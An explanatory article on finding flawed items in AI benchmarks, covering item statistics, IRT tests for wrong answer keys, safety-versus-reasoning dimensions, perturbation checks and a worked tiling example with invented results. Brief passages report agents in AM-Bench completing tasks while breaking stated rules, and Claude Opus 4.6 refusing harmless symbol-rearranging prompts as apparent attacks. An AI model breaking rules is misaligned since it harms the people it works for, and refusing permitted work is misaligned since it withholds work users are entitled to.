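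They used item-total correlation and two related statistics, average tetrachoric correlation and item scalability. The average tetrachoric correlation compares a question with every other question. For each pair, it uses the number of models that pass both questions (a), only the first (b), only the second (c), or neither (d). The correlation is positive when ad is greater than bc. The method estimates its size by assuming that a model answers a question correctly when a hidden continuous score crosses a threshold. Item scalability adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

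Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, as invalid. All three statistics found these questions faster than simpler measures, such as how much the models' results varied. But each statistic missed some.

Truong and colleagues then applied tetrachoric correlation to results from 40 to 91 models to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine, Thai school exams and AI safety, and the reviewers included two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. At best, 84% of the flagged questions in a benchmark (42 of 50) had a real flaw. This percentage doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

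The reviewers found several kinds of faults. In one GSM8K question, the answer was $7, and the checker rejected "$7.00" although the question itself writes prices that way. An econometrics question asks about "an identical situation to that of question 21" without including question 21. In a Thai question about counting nouns, the right answer was seven, but a scanning error had turned the Thai numeral for seven into the similar-looking one for three.

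A fault in a question can favour weaker models. One safety question, written in heavy slang, requests a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman, who runs a technology company. It is meant to test whether models repeat stereotypes about women. Models that failed to recognise the slang wrote about actual birds and got better marks.

Correcting such faults can greatly change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that when other researchers revised GSM8K, where about 5% of questions were invalid, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

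### Strong models that move away from the key

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a more specific test for wrong answer keys. Using results from 114 models on 20,986 multiple-choice questions, they fitted two curves for each question. In one, the chance of matching the key rises towards 1 as a model's ability increases, and in the other it falls towards 0. If the falling curve fits better, the question is suspect. A hard question with a correct key usually passes this test, because the few models that solve it are among the strongest.

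The test flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments that models gave for and against each answer key. Leaving out questions that were a matter of taste, it judged the key wrong for 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions. Its verdicts aren't fully independent evidence, since it may share other strong models' mistakes. Land and Bikel also checked by hand the questions with the strongest signals, except for a set of specialist science questions.

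A language model introduced one of the errors while adding wrong options to turn a calculus problem into a ten-way choice for the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key ended up marking 198.7 metres as correct. A later benchmark copied the question with the wrong key.

### Questions that measure something other than their label

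A question can be clear and correctly keyed but measure the wrong ability. To find such questions, a builder needs a model with more than one ability. With two, the expression a(θ − b) in the item response formula becomes

a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − c,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are a solver's two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are how much the question depends on each, and c sets its difficulty.

Suppose a safety test question has a₁ = 0.2 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning, and c = 0. A model with safety +1 and reasoning −1 passes it 21% of the time, while one with safety −1 and reasoning +1 passes it 79% of the time, so the less safe model gets the better safety score.

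*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, applies this method to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but the researchers didn't give the program these labels. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

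Most benchmarks measured what their builders intended. One exception was BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually group with safety benchmarks. Scores on it depended much more on general reasoning. In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid assumptions about age. A model can therefore get a low score on BBQ partly because it misreads the questions.

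WildJailbreak contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too often. The harmful requests were more closely related to safety and the harmless ones to reasoning, so the average score mixes safety with reasoning. In HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the questions about reproducing copyrighted lyrics were much less closely related to safety than the others.

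On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, models with stronger reasoning scored lower, because a model scores well by refusing or failing to supply that knowledge. If a builder mixed WMDP questions into a reasoning test, the questions would have negative item-total correlations and look as if they had wrong answer keys, even though they are sound.

The method finds the dimensions, but people have to name them by looking at which questions depend on each one, and the names can be hard to justify. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October 2026 audit of HarmBench, found that one dimension was too few to explain the results, but its exploratory analysis couldn't identify what the others represent.

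### Problems that nobody solves

If every solver fails a problem, its column contains only zeros, so it has no correlation with anything. The solvers' actual answers may still help. If ten models all answer 89 to a domino problem whose key is 55, the key is suspect. If they give ten different answers to the chessboard version, their failure is little evidence either way about the key. Land and Bikel found that all 108 generative models in their data disagreed with the key on 27 questions. They read all 27 and judged that 22 had wrong keys and 5 were matters of taste. But most of these questions were choices between two responses, many to simple requests such as recipes. On a hard exam, many solvers may share a wrong answer because they make the same mistake, as Putnam contestants did when they assumed that a shrinking polygon was turning into a circle.

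Another approach is to estimate difficulty without using the key. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, showed a model two problems at a time and asked which was harder, without solving either. They then gave each problem a score β such that

P(the model judges i harder than j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

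A problem that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the comparisons between them. Comparing every pair among 1,876 algebra problems would take about 1.76 million comparisons, but scores were nearly stable with 36 comparisons per problem, or 33,768 in all. The table shows how well the scores of two models matched other measures of difficulty.

| Compared with | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
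|---|---|---|
| Difficulty labels, 1,876 algebra problems | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Human results, 787 reading questions | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Human results, 34 entrance-exam problems | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| o3's own failures, the same algebra problems | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The high correlations in the top row are less impressive than they look because the labels mostly reflect which competition a problem came from, so a model could do well by recognising each competition's style. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for some competitions. The correlations with what people and models could solve are much lower. In the last row, o3 failed only 16.5% of the problems, so even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.67 if the scores follow a bell curve. The observed correlation of 0.24 is still far below that.

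Ballon and colleagues propose the method for problems that neither people nor models can solve, but they tested it only on collections where the best models score highly. The comparisons also don't distinguish depth from length, since a model may rate a problem as harder because it is longer. The comparisons could still help a test builder find faults. If a model rates a problem as easy and every solver fails it, the answer key or the checker may be wrong.

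Builders can also look at how a model writes its answer. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and low probabilities suggest that it is unsure. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared these probabilities and the length of the answers with experts' difficulty ratings on two collections of competition problems. The best of these measures had correlations of about 0.35 to 0.40 with the ratings. All the measures together, including whether the model got the answer right, explained only about 30% of the variation in the ratings in one collection and 18% in the other.

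The correlations fell below 0.10 on the hardest problems, 360 from the Putnam competition, where a test builder would most need the signal. The models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels of difficulty. Having only three levels makes a high correlation harder to reach, but contestants' scores still had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. Helzerman and colleagues tested six older models, none of them a reasoning model, so stronger models might show a clearer pattern.

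### Too few solvers, too much alike

Results from only six solvers can easily mislead. If three of the six pass a problem purely by luck, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they are the three weakest. Land and Bikel measured the effect of panel size by removing models and repeating their analysis. The table shows the share of the 100 most suspicious questions that had wrong answer keys, again as judged by GPT-5.4.

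| Models | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Models with similar designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. More elaborate statistics don't remove the need for a large, varied set of models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 set-ups and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable results for individual questions when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

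Models that have seen the answer key cause a different error. If several of the strongest solvers had memorised a wrong key, the question would look sound. One model in Land and Bikel's study, trained to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on some of the same questions.

Questions can also be too similar. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found evidence that results on some questions were linked in ways the models' general ability didn't explain. Questions are especially likely to be too similar when a program writes many of them from one template.

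Suppose a test has 30 sound problems and 50 domino boards whose answer keys are all shifted in the same way. A careful solver passes all the sound problems and none of the boards. A careless solver, whose mistake matches the shift in the keys, passes all the boards and 10 of the sound problems. The careless solver scores 60 and the careful one 30, so the boards appear to reward ability and the sound problems look suspect. A builder can reduce this risk by counting all problems from the same template as one problem in the total score.

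Sound problems can also look faulty because they test a rare skill. If solvers D, E and F are small models trained mainly on Thai, and A, B and C are stronger models that are poor at Thai, a fair question about Thai grammar will produce the same column as Problem 3. Removing every such question would leave a test that measures only the skills that most of its questions share.

A well-made wrong option can produce the same pattern of results as a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel's test flagged 6 of 165 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, although two experts had independently answered each one correctly. Weaker models' answers were spread almost at random, while stronger models chose the same plausible wrong answer. Because the results alone don't show which cause is responsible, Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review a question, not to change its answer.

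## Testing a problem by changing it and reading the failed attempts

Statistics can show that a problem is suspicious, but not why. To find out, a builder can change one thing about the problem, have the solvers try it again, and read the failed attempts.

Results also vary when the problem stays the same. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, ran two leading models twice on about 210 puzzles without changing the wording. Overall accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and a similar number went the other way. One attempt before a change and one after therefore show very little about a single problem. Five attempts before and five after are still too few, because a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail all five attempts 17% of the time.

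### Seven checks, in order

The order of the checks matters because the later ones depend on the first ones. For example, if the answer key is wrong, every pass rate measured later is meaningless.

| Check | What changes | Sign of artificial hardness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve it independently | The solver, who works without the key | The answer differs from the key | An assumption the solver shares with the author |
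| State the disputed fact | The statement gains one sentence | Failure turns into easy success | Missing facts that nobody has noticed |
| Clarify the wording | The phrasing, with no new facts | More solvers pass | A second reading that the editor didn't see |
| Rename and reorder | Names, labels and order | Plainer names raise the pass rate | Anything below the surface |
| Cut the number of parts | Twenty boards become one | Nearly everyone solves the short version | An idea needed only at full size |
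| Supply a tool | Solvers get a calculator, library or search program | Nearly everyone passes | Whether the tool saved labour or replaced the idea |
| Name the method | The statement explains how to proceed | Solvers still fail | A checker that rejects other methods |

An independent solver should start with exactly what other solvers will receive. A solver from the author's field may fill in an unstated convention without noticing, so it helps to ask them to list everything they assumed.

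When specialists write tasks, a reviewer often says that a fact is missing and the author replies that it is standard in the field. Bercovich asks the author to cite an authoritative source, and suggests adding the fact to the task to see how the difficulty changes. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing a one-sentence fact, and it is weak even if the author was right about the convention.

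*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports a large experiment of this kind. People had added requirements and, where needed, function names to its programming tasks. GPT-5 solved 8.4% of the tasks with only the problem statement and 25.9% with the additions, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 8.2% to 22.7%. Many of the original failures probably came from tests that demanded unstated details. Even with the additions, OpenAI later judged about 30% of the public tasks broken. Such additions also change what a task measures, so *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting their source and date.

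A solver may give no sign that information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on incomplete instructions, and one of its tasks left out a constraint. None of the 60 attempts succeeded. In 49 of them, the agent finished the job despite the omission but broke the rules.

Clarifying a problem's wording can also show that the original wording was adequate. For *FeatureBench* (2026), a senior engineer revised the machine-written prompts of 30 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 10% of the tasks both before and after the revision, and GPT-5.1-Codex went from 16.7% to 20%, a gain of one task.

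When renaming lowers the pass rate, the original may have been artificially easy because solvers recognised it, as Llama 3.3 seemed to do with the textbook logic formulas.

A builder can also add parts to a problem to see what effect they have. *REST* (2025) reports that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 54% of problems from the AIME, an American school competition, when given them one at a time, but only 17% when each prompt contained several. The individual problems were no harder. But making a problem smaller can remove its idea as well as its labour, as happens if a builder cuts the 8 by 8 domino board down to two rows.

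Bercovich recommends telling solvers which method to use as a test of the checker. This is the only check in which a pass rate that stays low is the bad sign. If solvers who know the method produce an accepted answer, the difficulty was in choosing the method. If they still fail, the checker may be too strict, although they may also be making mistakes in carrying out the method, as models did when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. The builder should then try a second valid method, because a checker built around the author's solution will accept the first even if it rejects other valid methods.

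### Comparing the failures with the crux

Whoever writes a hard problem should be able to name its crux, the step that makes it hard. In the July essay, Bercovich proposes comparing the named crux with the places where attempts fail. If every failed attempt goes wrong somewhere else, the problem is hard for the wrong reasons, and the writer has to change the instructions, the environment or the claim about the crux.

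Suppose an author says that the crux of the chessboard tiling problem is keeping a separate count for each pattern of dominoes that stick out from one column into the next. If solvers never think of this, their failures support the author's claim. If they set up the counts correctly and then make mistakes adding them up, the problem is testing arithmetic.

The published failures on SWE-Bench Pro allow a rough version of this check. Its builders wanted it to test long, realistic changes to software. GPT-5 sorted 541 of its own failed attempts by cause and attributed 380 (70%) to misuse of the agent's tools in attempts that never submitted a solution. A model's classification of failures isn't fully reliable, and the runs were limited to 50 turns and two dollars. Still, those 380 failures are weak evidence of whether GPT-5 could have designed the software changes.

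A low score may have a cause other than failed reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo each disguise. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by an average of 52%. The researchers read its responses and found that it had refused to process most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified them as attacks.

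Attempts that stop before the crux provide no evidence about it. Successful attempts are worth reading too, because they may avoid the crux, as when a student solves the Putnam clock problem with calculus.

Bercovich lists other reasons to look more closely, none of which is enough to reject a task:

- The pass rate swings on a tiny change, such as a small hint or a different software version.
- Several failed attempts reach the same wrong answer.
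- Reviewers still have serious objections after two or three rounds of changes.
- The instructions ask for many things or involve many files.
- The reference solution states the answer without working it out, or uses information that solvers don't have.
- The task has no clear connection to real work.
- Pass rates or costs vary greatly between runs.

If several failed attempts give the same answer, the key may be wrong or the problem may have a second reasonable reading. The answer may also be a natural mistake, so the builder has to work through it before changing the key.

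### The objection that hints make every problem easy

If a problem becomes easy under these checks, that alone doesn't prove its difficulty was artificial. A hint that gives away the key idea makes a deep problem look as weak as one that is hard only because it leaves out a fact. For example, the puzzle about the chessboard with two missing corners also becomes easy if you tell the solver to count the dark and light squares.

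Experiments support this objection. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models increasingly large portions of worked solutions to school word problems, AIME problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They reworded the solutions to leave out the final answer. Accuracy rose smoothly as the models saw more, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. Since this happened on established benchmarks, the pattern can't be unique to badly written problems.

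Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, describe the effect with a formula adapted from item response theory:

accuracy = b + (1 − b) / (1 + exp(−k(p + μ))).

Here p is the share of the solution that the solver sees, b is the chance of guessing correctly, k sets how steeply accuracy rises, and μ reflects the solver's ability relative to the problem. Showing more of the solution therefore has the same effect as making the solver more able. With b = 0, k = 20 and μ = −0.5, accuracy is 2% when the solver sees 30% of the solution, 50% when it sees half, and 98% when it sees 70%. Accuracy could rise this sharply because the added part of the solution reveals a deep idea, or because it reveals a fact that the problem withheld.

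In *Hint Tuning* (2026), 36% to 50% of the problems needed no hint, and a hint of a few reasoning steps was enough for another 23% to 33%. On most problems, some longer hints failed where shorter ones had worked.

Builders therefore need to ask whether the solver could have worked out the information in the hint. A capable solver should be able to work it out from the problem, the environment and the background knowledge the test assumes, within the time allowed, and then confirm that it is right.

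The chessboard hint passes this test. A solver can think of counting colours by looking at the board, and can confirm that the idea works because every domino covers one square of each colour. The hint makes the problem suddenly easy, but that isn't evidence that the difficulty was artificial. The function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint task fails the test. A programmer can't work out that name by thinking about the bug, and one who happened to choose it couldn't tell that the hidden tests required it. If revealing the name makes the task easy, the task was artificially hard.

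Real hints often supply missing requirements and also make the task easier to solve. When agents could see the tests for 30 FeatureBench tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10% to 60% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63.3%. The tests may have revealed requirements that the prompts omitted, but they also let the agents check their work and correct ordinary mistakes. To separate the two effects, a builder would have to check which of the tests' requirements followed from the prompt.

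Checking whether a solver could in principle derive the answer doesn't identify problems that are hard only because they take a lot of work. Anyone could in principle derive the product of two numbers with a thousand digits each, so a problem can pass this test and still require nothing but labour. Obscure theorems are a borderline case, because a solver might be able to prove one from scratch but not in the time available.

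### Experiments with changed mathematics problems

Other experiments compare changes that preserve a problem's solution method with changes that break it. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each, editing as few words as possible. The original method still works on the simple variant, but the hard variant needs a different and more difficult one.

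| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Lower scores on the hard variants are partly expected, since those problems need harder mathematics. To find a more specific cause, the researchers had to read the failed attempts. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard variant puts the presenters in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, which happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. In some attempts, Claude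 3.5 Sonnet dropped the new condition and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's came from applying a remembered method where it no longer worked. The sample is small and these models are now old, but the result suggests that if solvers pass the original problem and fail the hard variant by repeating the old method, the original probably tested recall of that method.

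Showing models the original problem with its solution helped on the simple variants. On the hard variants, it helped models solve some problems but misled them on others, so most models improved by less than 5%. A hint that lowers the pass rate may therefore be pointing models to the wrong method.

Huang and colleagues didn't allow models to run code, because a brute-force search program could solve many of the problems. If models had used one, the comparison would have been a poor test of whether they recognised that the method had to change.

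In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made larger changes to 1,051 Putnam problems. They renamed the variables in four ways, including with misleading names such as "surfacearea" for a volume. They also had a model move each problem to a new setting where the same proof plan should still work. Across 18 models, the most harmful renaming lowered accuracy by a median of 2.1 points, and the new setting lowered it by 10.3. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% in the new setting.

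Hao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to carry a plan into a new setting, but longer calculations may explain some of the drop in performance. One original problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made with two cones, and the answer is 2√5/5. The one-cone version can be solved with the same plan, but it leads to a cubic equation whose solution is about 1.552.

These results also show that a single comparison can mislead. After renaming, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had originally solved. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so it must also have solved many problems it had failed before. A builder who renamed one problem and ran it once could easily mistake this variation for a real effect of the renaming.

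Models then retried some of the problems they had failed only after the change, with the opening of an expert's solution, up to the first equation, as a hint. The hint helped them solve significantly more of the renamed problems than a plain second attempt did, but had no significant effect on those in a new setting. Even among the renamed problems, 55% to 60% of the failures remained. A problem that stays hard after a hint isn't necessarily deep, because the hint may have left out the step the solver needed.

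Golikov and colleagues disguised problems in ways that made them harder to read without changing the mathematics. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while one small open model's fell by 53%. A builder who tested only the small model would greatly overestimate how much such disguises affect the best models. But the direction of the text in a grid mattered even to Gemini, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows and 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

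### Who should review a problem

According to Bercovich, a reviewer should be able to solve the task and should have written one before. An earlier version of Terminal-Bench assigned reviewers at random. They had written tasks and could spot untidy instructions, but tidying the instructions doesn't fix a bad idea. Reviewers from outside the field can also mistake specialised language for depth. Subject experts are good at finding faults, but they can rarely certify a task unless they also understand the ways an agent might solve it or cheat.

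This kind of review takes a lot of time. Some of the best Terminal-Bench tasks took months of discussion and well over 40 hours of work between an author and a reviewer. At 40 hours each, a hundred tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Bercovich's answer is to publish fewer tasks.

AI reviewers cost less and, in Bercovich's experience, are very good at finding faults. But tasks get worse when authors also use AI to respond to the comments, because the reviewer can always ask for another definition or exception and the author can always add it. Each addition may be reasonable, but together they turn a practical problem into a long specification that nobody would write for real work. One AI judge called a task's instructions insufficient because a test assumed that a person was less than three metres tall, an objection that would have led an obedient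 author to add a pointless sentence. People still need to decide which objections matter and whether the task is worth doing.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. Hao and colleagues accepted a problem in a new setting only after five o3 judges had approved it unanimously twice in a row. If each judge independently missed a flaw 4% of the time, a flawed problem would have about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of getting all ten approvals. But copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws, so the true risk could be much closer to 4%. A manual audit of a tenth of the problems found no substantive errors, which is a better reason to trust them.

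### One problem through all the checks

Suppose a language model writes this problem for a test of mathematical insight:

*A depot has eight square floors, with 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 36 and 40 bays along each side. A pallet covers four bays in a row and must lie in line with the walls. Leaving the standard clearance, how many pallets can the depot hold at most?*

The answer key is 1,312, and the author says the crux is finding a colouring that limits the number of pallets. The table gives invented results for 40 attempts at each version.

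| Version | Right answer | Correct attempts | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,312 | 0 | 1,520 |
| Clearance stated | 1,312 | 7 | 1,224 |
| Directions clarified | 1,312 | 16 | 1,320 |
| Names and order changed | 1,312 | 15 | 1,320 |
| One floor instead of eight | 24 | 18 | 25 |
| One floor, optimisation program supplied | 24 | 40 | none |
| One floor, colouring named, no program | 24 | 40 | none |

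An independent solver gets 1,520 and says it assumed zero clearance. When the author explains that the clearance is one bay along every wall, the solver agrees with the key. The solver could not have worked out the clearance by reasoning. With zero clearance, the problem doesn't need the idea, because every side is a multiple of four and the pallets fill each floor completely.

With the clearance stated, the usable floors have sides of 10, 14 and so on up to 38. Many attempts now assume that all the pallets must point the same way, which gives an answer of 1,224. When the builder adds that each pallet may point in either direction, the number of correct attempts rises from 7 to 16.

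Calling the pallets tiles and shuffling the list of floors makes no clear difference. Cutting the eight floors to one with 12 bays along each side changes the result from 16 to 18, which could easily be chance. The extra floors only repeat the same reasoning, so the builder drops them.

The usable floor is now 10 by 10 bays, and most of the failed attempts divide 100 by 4 and answer 25. So many identical wrong answers are a reason to recheck the key, but the key is right. If we divide the floor into 2 by 2 blocks and colour them alternately dark and light, starting with dark in a corner, there are 13 dark blocks and 12 light ones, so 48 bays are light. Every pallet covers two dark bays and two light ones, so at most 24 pallets fit. All 24 fit when four 4 by 6 rectangles, each holding six pallets, are arranged around an empty 2 by 2 square in the centre.

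All 40 attempts succeed with a linear-programming tool, a standard kind of optimisation program. The program can prove the limit by finding weights for the bays. If each light bay has a weight of one half, every pallet has a total weight of 1 and the whole floor has a weight of 24, so at most 24 pallets fit. This proof replaces the colouring argument, so the problem belongs in a test that doesn't allow such tools.

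When the builder names the colouring in the statement and removes the program, all 40 attempts again reach 24. The checker rejects seven of them for writing "24 pallets", so the builder corrects the checker. The hint makes the problem much easier, but that doesn't count against it, because a solver could have found the colouring by asking why a 25th pallet never fits. The failures that remain without the hint also occur where the author predicted.

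The repaired problem is to find how many 4 by 1 tiles fit on a 10 by 10 board if each tile covers four whole squares. The puzzle is old, so the builder still has to find out whether the colouring in the 18 successful attempts was worked out or recalled.
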